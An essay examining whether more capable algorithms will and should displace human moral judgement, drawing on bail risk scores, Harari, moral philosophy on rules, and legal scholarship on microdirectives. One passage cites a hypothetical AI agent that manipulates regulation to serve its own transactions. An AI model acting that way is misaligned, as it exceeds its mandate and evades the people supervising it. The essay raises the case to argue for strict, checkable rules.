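# Does Algorithmic Decision-Making Displace Human Moral Judgement as AI Grows More Capable?

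## What it means for algorithms to displace moral judgement

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computed procedures to recommend or settle decisions that people would otherwise make. Courts, banks, hospitals, tax offices and employers all use it, with tools that range from a short points table to a large language model. Many of these decisions have a moral side because they determine things like whether someone goes to jail or gets a loan. People have long handled that side with general rules and their own judgement of the individual case. As AI systems gain intelligence, computing power and data, people may come to follow the systems' outputs instead. Whether they will is a separate question from whether they should.

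### One decision, made three ways

After an arrest in the United States, a court must decide whether to release the defendant on a promise to return, demand money as security (bail), or keep the defendant in jail until trial. *Pretrial Detention and Bail* (Stevenson and Mayson, 2017) describes the aims as getting defendants back to court, stopping them from obstructing justice, and preventing other crime in the meantime, all with as little intrusion on liberty as possible. These aims conflict. Suppose the police have arrested a woman for theft. She missed a court date two years ago, but she has a job and her elderly mother depends on her.

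A county can settle her case by rule. Many counties keep a bail schedule, a list that fixes an amount of money for each offence. Stevenson and Mayson cite a 2009 survey in which 64% of the counties had one. An official finds theft on the list and reads off the sum, without needing to ask about the mother or whether the defendant can pay. A bail schedule is a legal rule, but ethical rules work in a similar way. An *ethical rule* is a general requirement, such as "keep your promises", that people apply without recalculating its benefits in each case. The American Bar Association's standards include an ethical rule about bail, which is that wealth must not determine who waits for trial in jail. Bail schedules conflict with that rule whenever a defendant is poor, and from 2015 on several federal district courts held that fixed schedules which ignore ability to pay violate the Constitution.

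Elsewhere a statute lists factors for the judge to consider but gives little guidance on how to weigh them. The judge has to decide whether the missed court date matters more than the job, and whether the mother matters at all. This is *moral judgement*, which means working out what one ought to do in a particular case, including which considerations count and how much. In practice, Stevenson and Mayson report, bail hearings commonly last a few minutes, often by video and without a defence lawyer. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers four Utah counties where judges made the first decision without a hearing. They read a file with the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and whatever criminal history they chose to look up.

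The researchers randomly chose some defendants whose files would also include a score, so the same judge decided some cases with a score and others without. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges, uses the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. It produces two ratings from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violent offences. The scoring is the same everywhere, but a local step then turns the scores into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes this step as a deterministic formula that also reflects a jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance of misbehaviour. The calculation includes the woman's missed court date but not her mother.

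The PSA, together with its local formula, is a *decision algorithm*, meaning any computed procedure whose output recommends or settles a decision. A language model that drafted the bail ruling would be one too. The two differ greatly in *capability*, which is how well a system performs a task and which improves with better models, more computing power and more data. The PSA uses only nine inputs. Imai and colleagues already use language models to extract information from arresting officers' written statements, though only to evaluate the PSA, not to score anybody. It is easy to imagine a successor that reads the whole file.

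Suppose the printout recommends release and the judge releases her. He may have considered the recommendation alongside everything else he knew and found that it fitted, or he may have released her simply because the PSA recommended it. Only the second is *deference*, which means adopting a conclusion because of who or what gave it, not because one has weighed the reasons for it. He signs the same order in both cases, which is one reason deference is hard to measure.

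### Three forms of displacement

*Displacement* is the loss of human moral judgement from a decision. It can happen in at least three ways, which call for different evidence and remedies.

The most obvious form of displacement is removal, in which an institution lets an algorithm's output take effect without anyone looking at the case. A county would remove the judge, for example, if it connected the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) directly to the jail's release system. Removal is usually easy to detect because an official no longer handles a step in the procedure that one used to handle.

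In the next form, which might be called rubber-stamping, the official stays but adds no judgement. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), a survey of that country's law on automated administration, describes the risk that civil servants with legal discretion will stop using it and accept whatever the software suggests. The official then keeps *nominal authority*, the formal right to decide, but *real authority* belongs to whoever's view settles the outcome. A judge who honestly agrees with a score differs from a rubber-stamping official in that something in the file could have persuaded him to depart from it.

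European law has had to deal with this distinction between nominal and real authority. Schufa, a German company, predicts from statistical data how likely people are to repay their debts, and banks consult its scores before they lend. A bank employee may formally make the decision, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the score itself counts as an automated individual decision when it significantly determines the bank's refusal. Data protection law prohibits such decisions in principle. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer relay a commentator's objection that the ruling weakens protection in practice, because proving how much a human's part in a decision mattered is harder than checking whether a human took part.

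Judgement can also be missing because the person has lost the ability to exercise it. In a Nautilus interview, *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, the Israeli historian says that after a couple of years of following Google Maps, people no longer know their own city. They are free to ignore the app but have nothing to replace it with. A judge who had set bail from a printout for fifteen years might be in the same position if the system went down. This is *deskilling*, the loss through lack of practice of the ability to do a task, or to judge whether it is done well. Unlike rubber-stamping, it can't be cured by good intentions, because a deskilled judge may study the file with great care and still judge badly.

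One form of displacement can lead to another. Rubber-stamping plausibly deskills officials because it gives them no practice at judging, and an office loses little by removing deskilled officials. But the forms don't have to occur in this order, since an office can also remove staff whose skills are intact.

### Automation that displaces nothing

Not every automated decision is a loss of moral judgement, because some decisions involve no discretion. Germany's Administrative Procedures Act makes this distinction. Since 2017 it has let an authority fully automate a decision only if a specific legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation, which is room to assess for itself whether a legal standard is met. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find few practical examples so far, mainly vehicle registration and notices of public broadcasting fees owed.

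Whether people ought to pay for public broadcasting is a contested moral and political question. The German states answered it in a treaty, and the computer that prints the notices only applies their answer. A clerk typing the notices by hand would not exercise moral judgement either. Automation therefore displaces moral judgement only when the task it takes over still involves some.

How much discretion an official has is often unclear. German scholars point to phrases such as "prevailing public interest", which formally give the official no discretion but which nobody can apply without weighing one interest against another. Conversely, automation may be permissible when an authority has discretion on paper but has bound itself by internal guidelines, or when the facts leave only one lawful option. The Act also requires authorities that automate to consider facts that a citizen puts forward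 and the automatic procedure would miss, apparently because the legislature doubted that it had foreseen every case. Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 does not ban automating discretionary decisions and instead requires regular checks on the algorithms.

Bail falls somewhere in the middle. People in each jurisdiction choose the formula that turns PSA scores into recommendations, so they have settled part of the moral question in advance, such as how much risk the community should bear, but not what to do about the mother. If the judge follows the recommendation without thinking, nobody has weighed her situation, and some moral judgement has been lost. The bail schedule is a rule that involves no computing, and it can displace judgement just as thoroughly, so anyone who objects to the score has to explain why it is worse than the schedule.

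### Harari's forecast and a reply

The best-known version of the idea that algorithms will take over human decisions comes from Harari's book *Homo Deus*. He set out the argument in a New York lecture, transcribed as Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), which divides the history of authority into three stages. In medieval Europe authority came from God, and people with hard questions consulted scripture or a priest. Over the last two or three centuries humanism moved authority to human feelings. Voters decide who governs, customers decide what a good car is, and an act is ethically acceptable if it makes people feel good and harms nobody. Harari argues that authority is now moving again, to data and those who process it. He calls this new outlook "dataism", the view that with enough data about people, especially biometric data, and enough computing power, a company can build an algorithm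 that knows them better than they know themselves.

Harari proposes that people learn to trust algorithms through ordinary experience. A driver follows instinct and turns right when the app says left, then sits in traffic. After a few such evenings, the driver listens to the app. The algorithm only has to do better than the average human, not be perfect, and Harari thinks this is easy given how badly people choose what to study and whom to marry.

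He may predict this less firmly than his reputation suggests. In a 2016 newspaper essay, quoted in ArtsJournal's *In the Church of Big Data* (2016), he wrote that once such systems know him better than he knows himself, "authority will shift from humans to algorithms". In the lecture six months later, he insisted that he was describing possibilities and that people could still do something about them. He also does not recommend the change for every decision. He told Nautilus that handing over driving would save hundreds of thousands of lives, but that handing over the choice of whom to marry or vote for would be a bad idea. In another interview, Noema's *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’*, he said that the superiority of algorithms may turn out to be a myth, and that people may give them authority anyway because they believe in it.

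By January 2026 his focus had moved from recommendation engines to language models. At Davos, in the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he called AI an agent, no longer just a tool, and argued that it will take over anything made of words, including the legal system. He still thought that humans reason better for now and cannot get moral evaluation from AI, but he told his audience to prepare for that to change.

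In *Homo Deus*, Yuval Noah Harari predicted that "liberalism", a social order that leaves people free to run their own lives, would collapse. If Google knows which school suits a child best, he reasoned, the state has little reason to let a fallible parent choose. Daniel First, then a master's student in data science at Columbia University, disputes this prediction in a reply published in *AI & Society*. He argues that people have no reason to trust the algorithms, because companies design them with their own profit in mind, and that algorithms for life's big decisions mostly can't be built, because what matters in those decisions is particular to each person. In the Columbia Data Science Institute interview *Daniel First Data Science for Life Decisions*, he explained that prediction works well over short periods and in stable conditions, as when a bank wants to know which customers will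 close their accounts within a year. It is harder to predict whether someone will be happy as a doctor in ten years, since both the person and society will change. First expects people to use algorithms as advisers that point out options and facts they overlooked. Even if computers could make many of our decisions, he adds, liberalism as a political system would survive.

 

First's point about profit is weak as a prediction. Google Maps is a commercial product too, and drivers follow it. People may trust a system despite having good reason not to, and Harari's remark about myth allows for this. The point about particular lives is stronger, though part of it concerns the data and methods of 2017, and more capable systems might weaken it. One of First's examples concerns what an organisation ought to want, which no amount of computing power could settle. A hockey league asked a friend of his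 for an algorithm to optimise its schedule, but had not made clear whether the schedule should spare the players travel, earn the league money or please the fans.

### The displacement argument

Harari's story is mostly about personal choices, and it mixes what will happen with what would be wise. A more exact version, which covers judges and officials as well as people choosing a career, has five premises:

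1. Rules and personal judgement are aids for deciders who are short of information and time.
2. As capability grows, algorithms decide better than either.
3. People and institutions already defer to algorithms, in fact if not in name.
4. Deference rises with capability.
5. Once the algorithm is better, humans have no good ground to override it or to keep the decision.

Call this the *displacement argument*. Its conclusion is that growing capability will, and should, move moral decisions from people to algorithms.

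Premise 1 brings ethics into the argument by treating moral rules as shortcuts, like a county's bail schedule. The county uses the schedule because nobody has time to investigate every defendant, and it would have little reason to keep it if it had unlimited time and information. Similarly, the premise assumes that people need "keep your promises" only because they can't work out the consequences of each promise. If some rules are more than shortcuts, better calculation doesn't make them obsolete.

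Premise 2 depends on what "better" means. The PSA could become much better at predicting arrests without becoming better at deciding whom to detain. Imai and colleagues note that a risk score estimates what would happen without an intervention, so it gives no information about how a defendant would respond to one. The argument works only if "better" means better at the whole decision in both premise 2 and premise 5.

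Premise 3 is about the present and premise 4 is about a trend, so someone could accept premise 3 and reject premise 4. Officials might defer out of habit, or because following the software protects them from blame, and in that case a more capable system would not necessarily get more deference than a crude one. Premise 5 is the only one that is explicitly about what people ought to do. It denies both that people have good grounds to *override* an algorithm, which means making a decision that departs from its recommendation, and that they have good grounds to keep the decision in human hands in the first place. These claims are different, because a defendant might have a right to a human judge even if that judge would be wise to follow the score every time.

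Premises 1 to 4 support the forecast that moral decisions will pass to algorithms, while premises 1, 2 and 5 support the recommendation that they should. Either could be right without the other. Judges might come to follow a bail score that is no better than they are, because it looks scientific and the docket is long. The forecast would then be correct, but the recommendation would be unsupported. Or a score might produce better decisions than judges do, and judges might ignore it for decades despite having no good reason to depart from it.

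## Whether more intelligence and data make moral and legal rules unnecessary

According to the first premise of the displacement argument, rules are aids for people who are short of information and time. John Stuart Mill defended a version of this idea in *Utilitarianism* (1861) by comparing morality to navigation. Sailors can't stop to calculate the positions of the stars, so they carry the Nautical Almanac, in which astronomers have done the calculations in advance. Similarly, rules such as "don't lie" summarise what earlier generations learned about which acts help and harm people. A ship with satellite navigation hardly needs the Almanac, so if moral rules serve the same purpose, a system that can calculate the consequences of actions well enough should make them unnecessary too.

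### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

Mill's comparison relies on a distinction that the philosopher R. Eugene Bales drew in a 1971 article. A *criterion of rightness* states what makes an act right, while a *decision procedure* is a method for choosing what to do. Act-utilitarianism's criterion is that the right act is the available one with the best overall consequences. Critics had objected that nobody could live by this theory because nobody has time to work out the consequences of everything they do. Bales replied that this is an objection to calculation as a decision procedure, which act-utilitarians needn't recommend. For example, an emergency treatment may be right because the patient recovers, yet a doctor who follows a checklist may save more patients than one who reasons from first principles.

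So the criterion stays the same, while the best procedure depends on who is deciding and with what resources. Non-utilitarians can think of rules this way too. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from the agreement that everyone affected would reach if they had perfect information and unlimited time to bargain. They suggest scoring an arrangement by multiplying each person's gains from it, so an arrangement that leaves someone with no gain scores zero. Since nobody can hold such a negotiation over every decision, they propose that an AI system choose among methods that use fewer resources. It could simulate the bargaining, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or apply a rule, which they treat as the stored result of an earlier bargain. It should pick the method with the highest expected benefit after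 a deduction for the resources the method uses. On their account, a rule is about the least demanding method and the least accurate, so cheaper computing would weaken the case for rules here too.

J. J. C. Smart argued in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956) that it is irrational to follow a rule when one knows that breaking it would do more good. He rejected the view that an act is right if it follows a rule that does the most good when people generally follow it. Smart imagined promising a friend who is dying on a desert island that the friend's fortune will go to a jockey club. Nobody else heard the promise, and after returning home the survivor could give the money to a hospital that would do far more good with it. Smart thought that a survivor who knows this and still pays the jockey club is guilty of "superstitious rule-worship". He accepted rules of thumb for when there is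 no time to think, but denied that rules bind a person who has already done the calculation correctly.

### Hare's archangel and prole

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare used two imaginary extremes to explain how the need for moral principles depends on a thinker's abilities and weaknesses. The archangel has superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, including bias towards himself or his friends. When he meets a new situation, he takes in all its details and the consequences of every option at once, and works out what to do. Hare calls this critical thinking, and because the archangel can always do it, he doesn't need general principles. The prole, named after the proles in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, can't think critically at all and has human weaknesses to an extreme degree, so he needs simple general principles learned from other people.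 Real people resemble both to some degree, and Hare advised them to choose their principles by critical thinking in a calm moment and then mostly stick to them under pressure.

Hare's account implies that as a reasoner's powers grow, it should calculate in more cases and rely on principles in fewer. But this holds only if it improves in all of the archangel's qualities, which are thought, knowledge and impartiality. More computing power improves thought and more data improves knowledge, but neither removes partiality. An official who takes bribes would still be partial if he were more intelligent, and he would be better at justifying his decisions.

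Progress from what Hare called a prole, who has to rely on rules, to an archangel, who can reason without them, may also be uneven. A reasoner that is halfway there has to know which of its own calculations to trust. Hare wanted people to keep to their principles even when breaking one seemed best, because they are more likely to have miscalculated than to have found a real exception. This advice would stop applying to a reasoner whose exceptions nearly always turned out well, but somebody would have to be able to tell whether they did.

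Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, give something like the archangel a mathematical form. Their "unbounded moral agent" represents everyone whom a decision could affect and follows the effects indefinitely into the future. It gives a sequence of acts α, in a world ω, the value

M*(α, ω) = Σ γᵗ U(s(t)),

where s(t) is everyone's condition at time t, U measures how good that condition is, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later times less weight. Finite reasoners save effort in two ways. They look only so many steps ahead, and they lump people together. Once a reasoner has lumped people together it has to treat them identically, which is what a bail schedule does to everyone charged with theft. Kanwal and colleagues call the expected loss from such simplifications "moral regret". A reasoner with more resources can draw finer distinctions and look further ahead,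 so its regret can fall. They take U as given, though. Errors in their framework come from lumping and from stopping early, and never from a mistake about what is good.

Hare thought that an archangel couldn't make that mistake either. He argued that the logic of moral words, together with full knowledge of everyone's preferences, leads to a form of utilitarianism that requires satisfying those preferences as far as possible. Many philosophers reject this argument. If they are right, an archangel could know every fact about the woman arrested for theft, her mother and the county, and still have a moral question to answer.

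An archangel who lives among ordinary people also has a reason to keep rules, however capable he is. His neighbours can't follow his calculations, so they can make plans that depend on him only if he reliably does what he said he would do.

### A simple model of when to keep a rule

The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers, but it separates things that premise 1 runs together. Suppose that following a rule costs *m*, because the rule is crude and sometimes gives the wrong answer. It also yields a benefit *a*, because other people can rely on it. Calculating case by case costs *c* in effort and *e* in errors. Then it makes sense to keep the rule when

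m − a < c + e.

| Situation | m | a | c + e | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited reasoner | 3 | 2 | 4 | Rule, since 1 < 4 |
| Capable reasoner | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | Calculation, since 1 > 0.5 |
| Capable reasoner, and others rely heavily on the rule | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | Rule, since −1 < 0.5 |

Premise 1 fits the first two rows, where the rule is better only because calculation takes a lot of resources. In the last row, people gain more from relying on the rule than they lose from its crudeness. Since *c + e* can't fall below zero, the rule would be better at any level of capability.

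*Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on how AI systems should weigh moral theories against each other, says that rules both save computation and make coordination easier. It also recommends trusting rules less in novel situations, where following them strictly may turn out badly, and trusting forecasts of consequences less when those consequences are very uncertain. In the model's terms, novelty raises *m* and uncertainty raises *e*. A novel situation often raises both, so novelty alone isn't enough to decide whether to drop the rule.

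An act-utilitarian may object to listing *a* separately, because a good calculator would already count damage to trust among the consequences of breaking a promise. But much of the benefit of a promise comes from other people knowing in advance that the promise-maker won't reconsider. D. H. Hodgson argued in 1967 that perfect act-utilitarians who knew this about each other couldn't make useful promises at all. Suppose Ann promises to meet Ben at noon. She will go only if going is best, and it is best only if Ben will be there. Ben, in turn, has reason to be there only if he expects Ann. Her promise doesn't break this circle. David Lewis replied in 1972, discussing the similar case of telling the truth, that the circle is harmless. If both expect people to keep their word, keeping it is best for both, and nothing about being rational or utilitarian rules out that expectation. Lewis seems right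 about this. But his calculators rely on a shared convention, which is very like a rule, and that convention gives them no reason to pay the jockey club, since nobody is waiting for the money.

The errors in *e* are also of two kinds. Some are errors of prediction, such as expecting a defendant to miss court who would have turned up, and more data reduces these. Others are errors about what matters, such as giving no weight to what happens to the defendant's mother. Data alone doesn't reduce these, because a system could predict exactly what will happen to her and still ignore it. Suppose that 1.5 of the limited reasoner's 4 is error about what matters. Then even effortless calculation with perfect foresight leaves a loss of 1.5, which is more than the rule's net loss of 1, so following the rule is still better. But a rule may also have a mistake about what matters built into it, as bail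 schedules do when they ignore whether a defendant can pay. That makes *m* larger and weakens the case for the rule.

### Rules that may not be aids at all

The rules discussed so far are a means to something else, whether good consequences or a fair bargain. Many philosophers think that some moral rules aren't like this. In the *Groundwork* (1785), Immanuel Kant considers a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. Kant objects that the man uses the lender merely as a means, since the lender couldn't possibly agree to being treated this way. Showing that the loan would do a lot of good doesn't answer that objection.

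In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross imagined a case where keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would let you produce 1,001 units for someone else, with everything else equal. He thought it plainly false that you ought to break the promise for one extra unit. He accepted that a large enough gain would justify breaking it, but thought no formula could determine how large. On his view, someone who takes promises seriously still has to exercise moral judgement.

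Robert Nozick went further in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He distinguished between treating respect for rights as a goal and treating rights as constraints on what anyone may do. Imagine a mob that will kill several people unless the authorities punish somebody for a crime, and the only person they can punish is innocent. If the goal is to have as few rights violations as possible, they should punish him. If his rights are a constraint, they may not, even though more violations will follow. (Nozick left open whether constraints give way when the alternative is a catastrophe.)

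The model doesn't apply to constraints. In the model, *m* was supposed to measure the good that an agent loses by following a rule, but losing that good isn't a mistake if the agent shouldn't have been pursuing it. For example, the American Bar Association has a rule that wealth must not determine who waits for trial in jail. If a future risk score provided convincing evidence that jailing poor defendants prevents more crime than jailing rich ones, a person who thinks of the rule as a shortcut to public safety would have to reconsider it, while a person who thinks of it as a constraint could accept the finding and keep the rule. The second person might still want a capable system's help, for instance to detect when bail amounts are keeping people in jail for being poor.

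Consequentialists have several replies. Hare argued that people have strong feelings about promises and rights because they were brought up with good principles for ordinary life. He thought these feelings were poor evidence about cases like Ross's, since nobody ever knows that breaking a promise will produce exactly one extra unit of good. This explains a lot, but similar explanations can be given for the feeling that more good is better than less, which Hare's own view depends on.

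Another reply is that constraints are paradoxical. If violating rights is so terrible, it seems odd to forbid one violation that would prevent five. Nozick answered that each person has only one life, and nobody may sacrifice it for an overall good that this person doesn't share in. But the mob's victims also have only one life each, and it is hard to see which side has the better argument.

Consequentialists can also count broken promises as bad in themselves. If breaking a promise lowers an outcome's value by two units, Ross's example is no longer a problem for them. Nozick's example is harder for them to answer, because if violations are simply counted as bad, the authorities should still punish the innocent man when doing so prevents several other violations. To avoid this, each agent would have to treat its own violations as worse than everybody else's. A designer could build such a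 goal into an algorithm, but the constraint would then remain as part of the calculation, and the designer would have had to decide to include it.

Strict rules can also be defended on consequentialist grounds, because people calculate badly when they have something to gain. Kant noticed that people tend to quibble with strict duties until the duties suit their wishes. Officials who may make exceptions for good reasons are likely to find many such reasons when the case involves a friend. A rule without exceptions removes that opportunity. Intelligence may not help much, because clever people can argue more convincingly for what they already wanted.

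An algorithm has no friends to favour and no personal finances to protect, which is a real advantage over some officials. But its owner has interests, as Daniel First pointed out about companies that design for profit, and an AI agent might act on interests of its own. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, imagines an agent that uses its influence over regulation to write lenient cryptocurrency rules that make its own transactions easier. A strict rule may become more valuable as such an agent grows more capable, because its supervisors would find it harder to fault its arguments for an exception but could still see that it had broken the rule.

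### Microdirectives

Lawmakers also have to choose between crude rules and laws that require judgement in each case. Lawyers call a speed limit of 55 miles per hour a rule. Drivers know in advance what it requires, but it is too slow for an empty road in good weather and too fast for ice. A law that tells people to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. It can fit every situation, but drivers may not learn what it required of them until a judge decides.

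Casey and Niblett predicted in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2015) that technology would end this trade-off by producing a new form of law, the microdirective. They use speed limits as their example. Lawmakers first state an objective. In a 2019 essay, *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, Casey and Niblett point out that the objective can't just be to minimise accidents, because the best speed limit would then be zero. Lawmakers therefore have to decide how much travel time, pollution and fuel matter compared with accidents, and put a number on each, which data can't do for them. A predictive algorithm then estimates how different speeds would affect these outcomes in different conditions, and turns the objective into a vast catalogue of simple commands. When somebody drives to work, the machine picks the command that fits conditions such as weather and traffic, and displays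 a speed on the dashboard. The speed changes with the conditions, without any action by a legislature or a court.

Robinson (2017), in *A Normative Evaluation of Algorithmic Law*, shows how quickly the catalogue grows. Combining 24 hours of the day, three kinds of weather, five types of road and three grades of driving history gives 1,080 separate speed limits, far more than any legislature would write, though the driver sees only one of them. In the model, a microdirective lowers *m* by fitting the situation, and it keeps at least part of *a* by telling the driver what to do before she acts. Smart traffic lights already work somewhat like this. Casey and Niblett compare a yield sign to a standard and a stop sign to a clumsy rule, while smart lights process large amounts of traffic data and show the driver only red or green.

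Casey and Niblett see limits to the idea, because lawmakers can't program an objective they haven't agreed on. In criminal sentencing, for example, some people want retribution and others want deterrence, and these aims call for different information about the offender. Older forms of law may last in such areas. If lawmakers can't agree on an objective but like how judges have been ruling, they could instead have an algorithm predict how judges would rule and make its predictions binding. This might work for deciding who counts as an employee for tax purposes. *VERDICT* (2026), a system for predicting court judgments, borrows the idea by turning experience from past cases into a growing store of precise directives. But an algorithm that copies judges also copies any biases they share. Casey and Niblett concede that once it replaces judges, there may be no new decisions to learn from, in which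 case the law would stop developing.

Robinson also worries about freedom. Machine learning finds connections that nobody expected. For example, people who buy birdseed tend to be good credit risks, and people who drive riskily also tend to make risky financial decisions. An algorithm that used any predictor of accidents might lower a woman's speed limit because of how she had handled her money. Even if its predictions were accurate on average, she could reasonably complain that her finances were none of the traffic authority's business.

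### Flexible standards instead of precise commands

In *Law's Algorithm*, McGinnis and Wasick (2015) looked at the same technology and expected computation to favour standards. McGinnis summarises the argument in Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*. The main drawback of a standard is that people can't tell in advance how a court will apply it. In the 1990s Montana replaced its numerical speed limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. A lot of litigation followed, and the state's supreme court struck the law down because it didn't give drivers enough notice of what it required. McGinnis suggests that an app in the car could soon use earlier decisions and sensor data to predict what speed a court would consider reasonable in the current conditions. Montana could then have a flexible law that still gave drivers enough notice.

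Both schemes put a number on the driver's dashboard, so she might not notice any difference unless she disagrees with it. Under a microdirective the number is the law, and if she exceeds it she has broken the law unless she can show that the machine malfunctioned. Under a standard the number is only a forecast, so she can try to persuade a judge that her speed was reasonable because she was driving an injured child to hospital. This leaves room for human moral judgement in cases that nobody foresaw, though perhaps not much in practice. McGinnis and Wasick themselves expect that, with good enough legal search, "the search engine itself will effectively become the law" (quoted in Robinson). If nearly everyone follows the app, few cases will reach a court, and the app would have few new decisions to draw on, as would Casey and Niblett's copy of the judges.

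### The objection from the rule of law

Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, argue that a society run mainly by personalised commands would have replaced law with management. They don't object to all such commands. A blood alcohol limit is the same for every driver, but alcohol affects drivers differently, so the limit lets some dangerous people drive and stops some safe ones. Endicott and Yeung could accept a system that monitored how each person was driving and told them when they had become unsafe. They also don't object in principle to computerised driving tests or smart traffic lights, since nobody needs to take responsibility for which lane gets the green light.

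Two law professors, Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz, have proposed that when people die without a will, an algorithm should infer from their data who they would have wanted to inherit. Endicott and Yeung consider extending the proposal to people who did leave a will. Wills get out of date and people make them carelessly, so a good enough algorithm might track a person's wishes better than her own will does. They argue that replacing the will for this reason would misunderstand what a will is for. A woman who makes a will is disposing of her property, and is responsible for what she does with it, rather than giving the state evidence of her preferences. Similarly, if a machine correctly predicts that she would like to give her uncle a present and sends him one, he has nothing to thank her for. They apply the same reasoning to marriage, even if an algorithm could predict better than the couple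 whether they will be happy.

This is a more serious problem for premise 1 than doubts about the quality of the predictions. The law of wills gives people the power to decide who inherits. It doesn't approximate a better answer that existed before they decided, so a machine with more data has nothing to improve. Promises seem to work similarly. Smart's dying friend wanted to decide where his money would go, and a survivor who gives it to the hospital takes that decision away from him. A consequentialist may be right that deciding for oneself is valuable and should count in the calculation, but then the calculation will favour keeping wills and promises, however good the calculator gets.

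Endicott and Yeung also defend uniform rules. Everybody has to drive on the same side of the road, whichever side would suit them best, which is a clear case of *a* exceeding *m*. The voting age is a less obvious example. A personalised test might track maturity better than age does, since some sixteen-year-olds are more mature than some thirty-year-olds, but it would require the state to grade its citizens' judgement before letting them vote. By setting a single voting age, the state refuses to do that. They would also keep courts in human hands, even if a machine could predict every ruling, because they think a community has to be able to answer for its decisions with reasons.

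They admit that they can't say in general which matters need law, and they argue mostly from examples. A defender of microdirectives could concede that wills, marriage, votes and courts need law and still argue for replacing many ordinary regulations. Their argument probably doesn't rule out personalised speed limits, given what they allow for alcohol.

Kolt's objection to rules that adapt in real time would also apply to speed limits. Drawing on a tradition in legal philosophy that includes Lon Fuller, he argues that such rules lack the generality and publicity that law requires, and amount to arbitrary power. Casey and Niblett's driver doesn't know what instruction the driver beside her has, or why it differs, even though her own instruction is clearer than the ones drivers have now. People can argue about a 55-mile-per-hour limit at a public meeting and vote out whoever set it, but they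 would find it much harder to campaign against a catalogue of instructions that nobody has read and that may have changed in the past few hours. Publishing the objective and its weights would help, though the driver still wouldn't know whether the machine had applied them fairly to her.

Kolt also worries that AI agents might catch nearly all minor offences, most of which officials now miss. This could crush civil disobedience and punish people who want to challenge a law before their challenge reaches court. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, set aside predictive technology and discuss code that makes violations impossible or nearly so, such as the satellite control that keeps a golf cart on its path. In their view, something guides people as a norm only if they could practicably disobey it. By this test, a speed limit shown on a dashboard is still a norm, but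 it stops being one if the car cannot exceed it. They expect the balance between law and other ways of controlling behaviour to keep shifting, and they warn against exaggerating how new the change is.

### Capable systems that follow rules

Some recent work suggests that the use of rules could grow as AI systems improve. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an arrangement in which software can check each act of an AI agent against law written as code. If a legislature amended a provision, the requirements would change for every agent whose instructions refer to it. People want these rules because the agent acts too fast for anyone to judge each act separately, not because it lacks intelligence. The paper also reports a limit that Australian commentators have pointed out. Rules that spell out exactly what to do are easy to turn into code, but when a provision calls for judgement, a person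 still has to decide.

Eric Posner and his collaborators compared human judges with language models in experiments that he described in an April 2026 lecture. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises the lecture. In a war crimes case, the human judges leaned slightly towards a sympathetic defendant, while the models ignored sympathy and applied the law. In a case about which jurisdiction's law should govern, the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and made none. The models behaved more like very accurate proles, whereas a believer in premise 1 might have expected better calculators to rely less on rules. Posner doubts that applying rules this strictly makes the models better judges. He noted that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked his audience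 whether they would want law students as judges. He suggested that the models had learned from the "official story" that judges give in their opinions, which leaves out much of what moves them. If he is right, different training or instructions might produce a model that gives weight to sympathy, and someone would have to decide how much weight it should get.

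## What an algorithm predicts and what someone must still value

Somebody has to decide how much weight sympathy should get in a courtroom, and the same is true of almost everything else an algorithm takes into account. A decision needs a prediction of what will happen under each option and a valuation, which is a view of how much each outcome matters. More data and computing power clearly improve predictions. But Premise 2 of the displacement argument, that algorithms come to decide better than rules or personal judgement, also requires good valuations, which somebody has to supply.

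### The same forecast, opposite decisions

Take the woman arrested for theft again, and suppose an algorithm estimates the probability *p* that she will commit another offence if the judge releases her. The judge can make two kinds of mistake. Detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble has a cost, C1, and releasing someone who goes on to offend has a cost, C2. These costs cover everything that matters morally, including the defendant's job, her mother's care and any future victim's injuries. If the judge detains her, the expected cost is (1 − p)C1. If he releases her, it is pC2. Detention is therefore the better choice when

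pC2 > (1 − p)C1, or equivalently p > C1/(C1 + C2).

Suppose *p* is 0.3. A judge who thinks a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful detention sets C1 at 1 and C2 at 4, which gives a threshold of 0.2, so he detains her. A judge who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad has a threshold of 0.5 and releases her. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A judge who applied his ratio to bail would have a threshold of about 0.91 and would release almost everyone. All of these judges accept the forecast, and more evidence about the woman wouldn't settle their disagreement.

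An institution that uses a score this way can't avoid weighing one kind of error against the other. If a county detains everybody who scores above 0.2, it treats a wrongful release as four times as bad as a wrongful detention, even if nobody there has thought about it. Standard classification software often uses a cut-off of 0.5 unless someone changes it, which amounts to a moral judgement that the two errors are equally bad. Counties that use the Public Safety Assessment make this choice in their local formula.

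Better prediction does make the ratio matter less. An algorithm that separated defendants more sharply by risk would give fewer of them a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, where the judges disagree. If it were perfect, *p* would always be 0 or 1, and every threshold in between would give the same decision. So a defender of premise 2 could argue that more capable algorithms gradually remove the need for the moral part of the decision.

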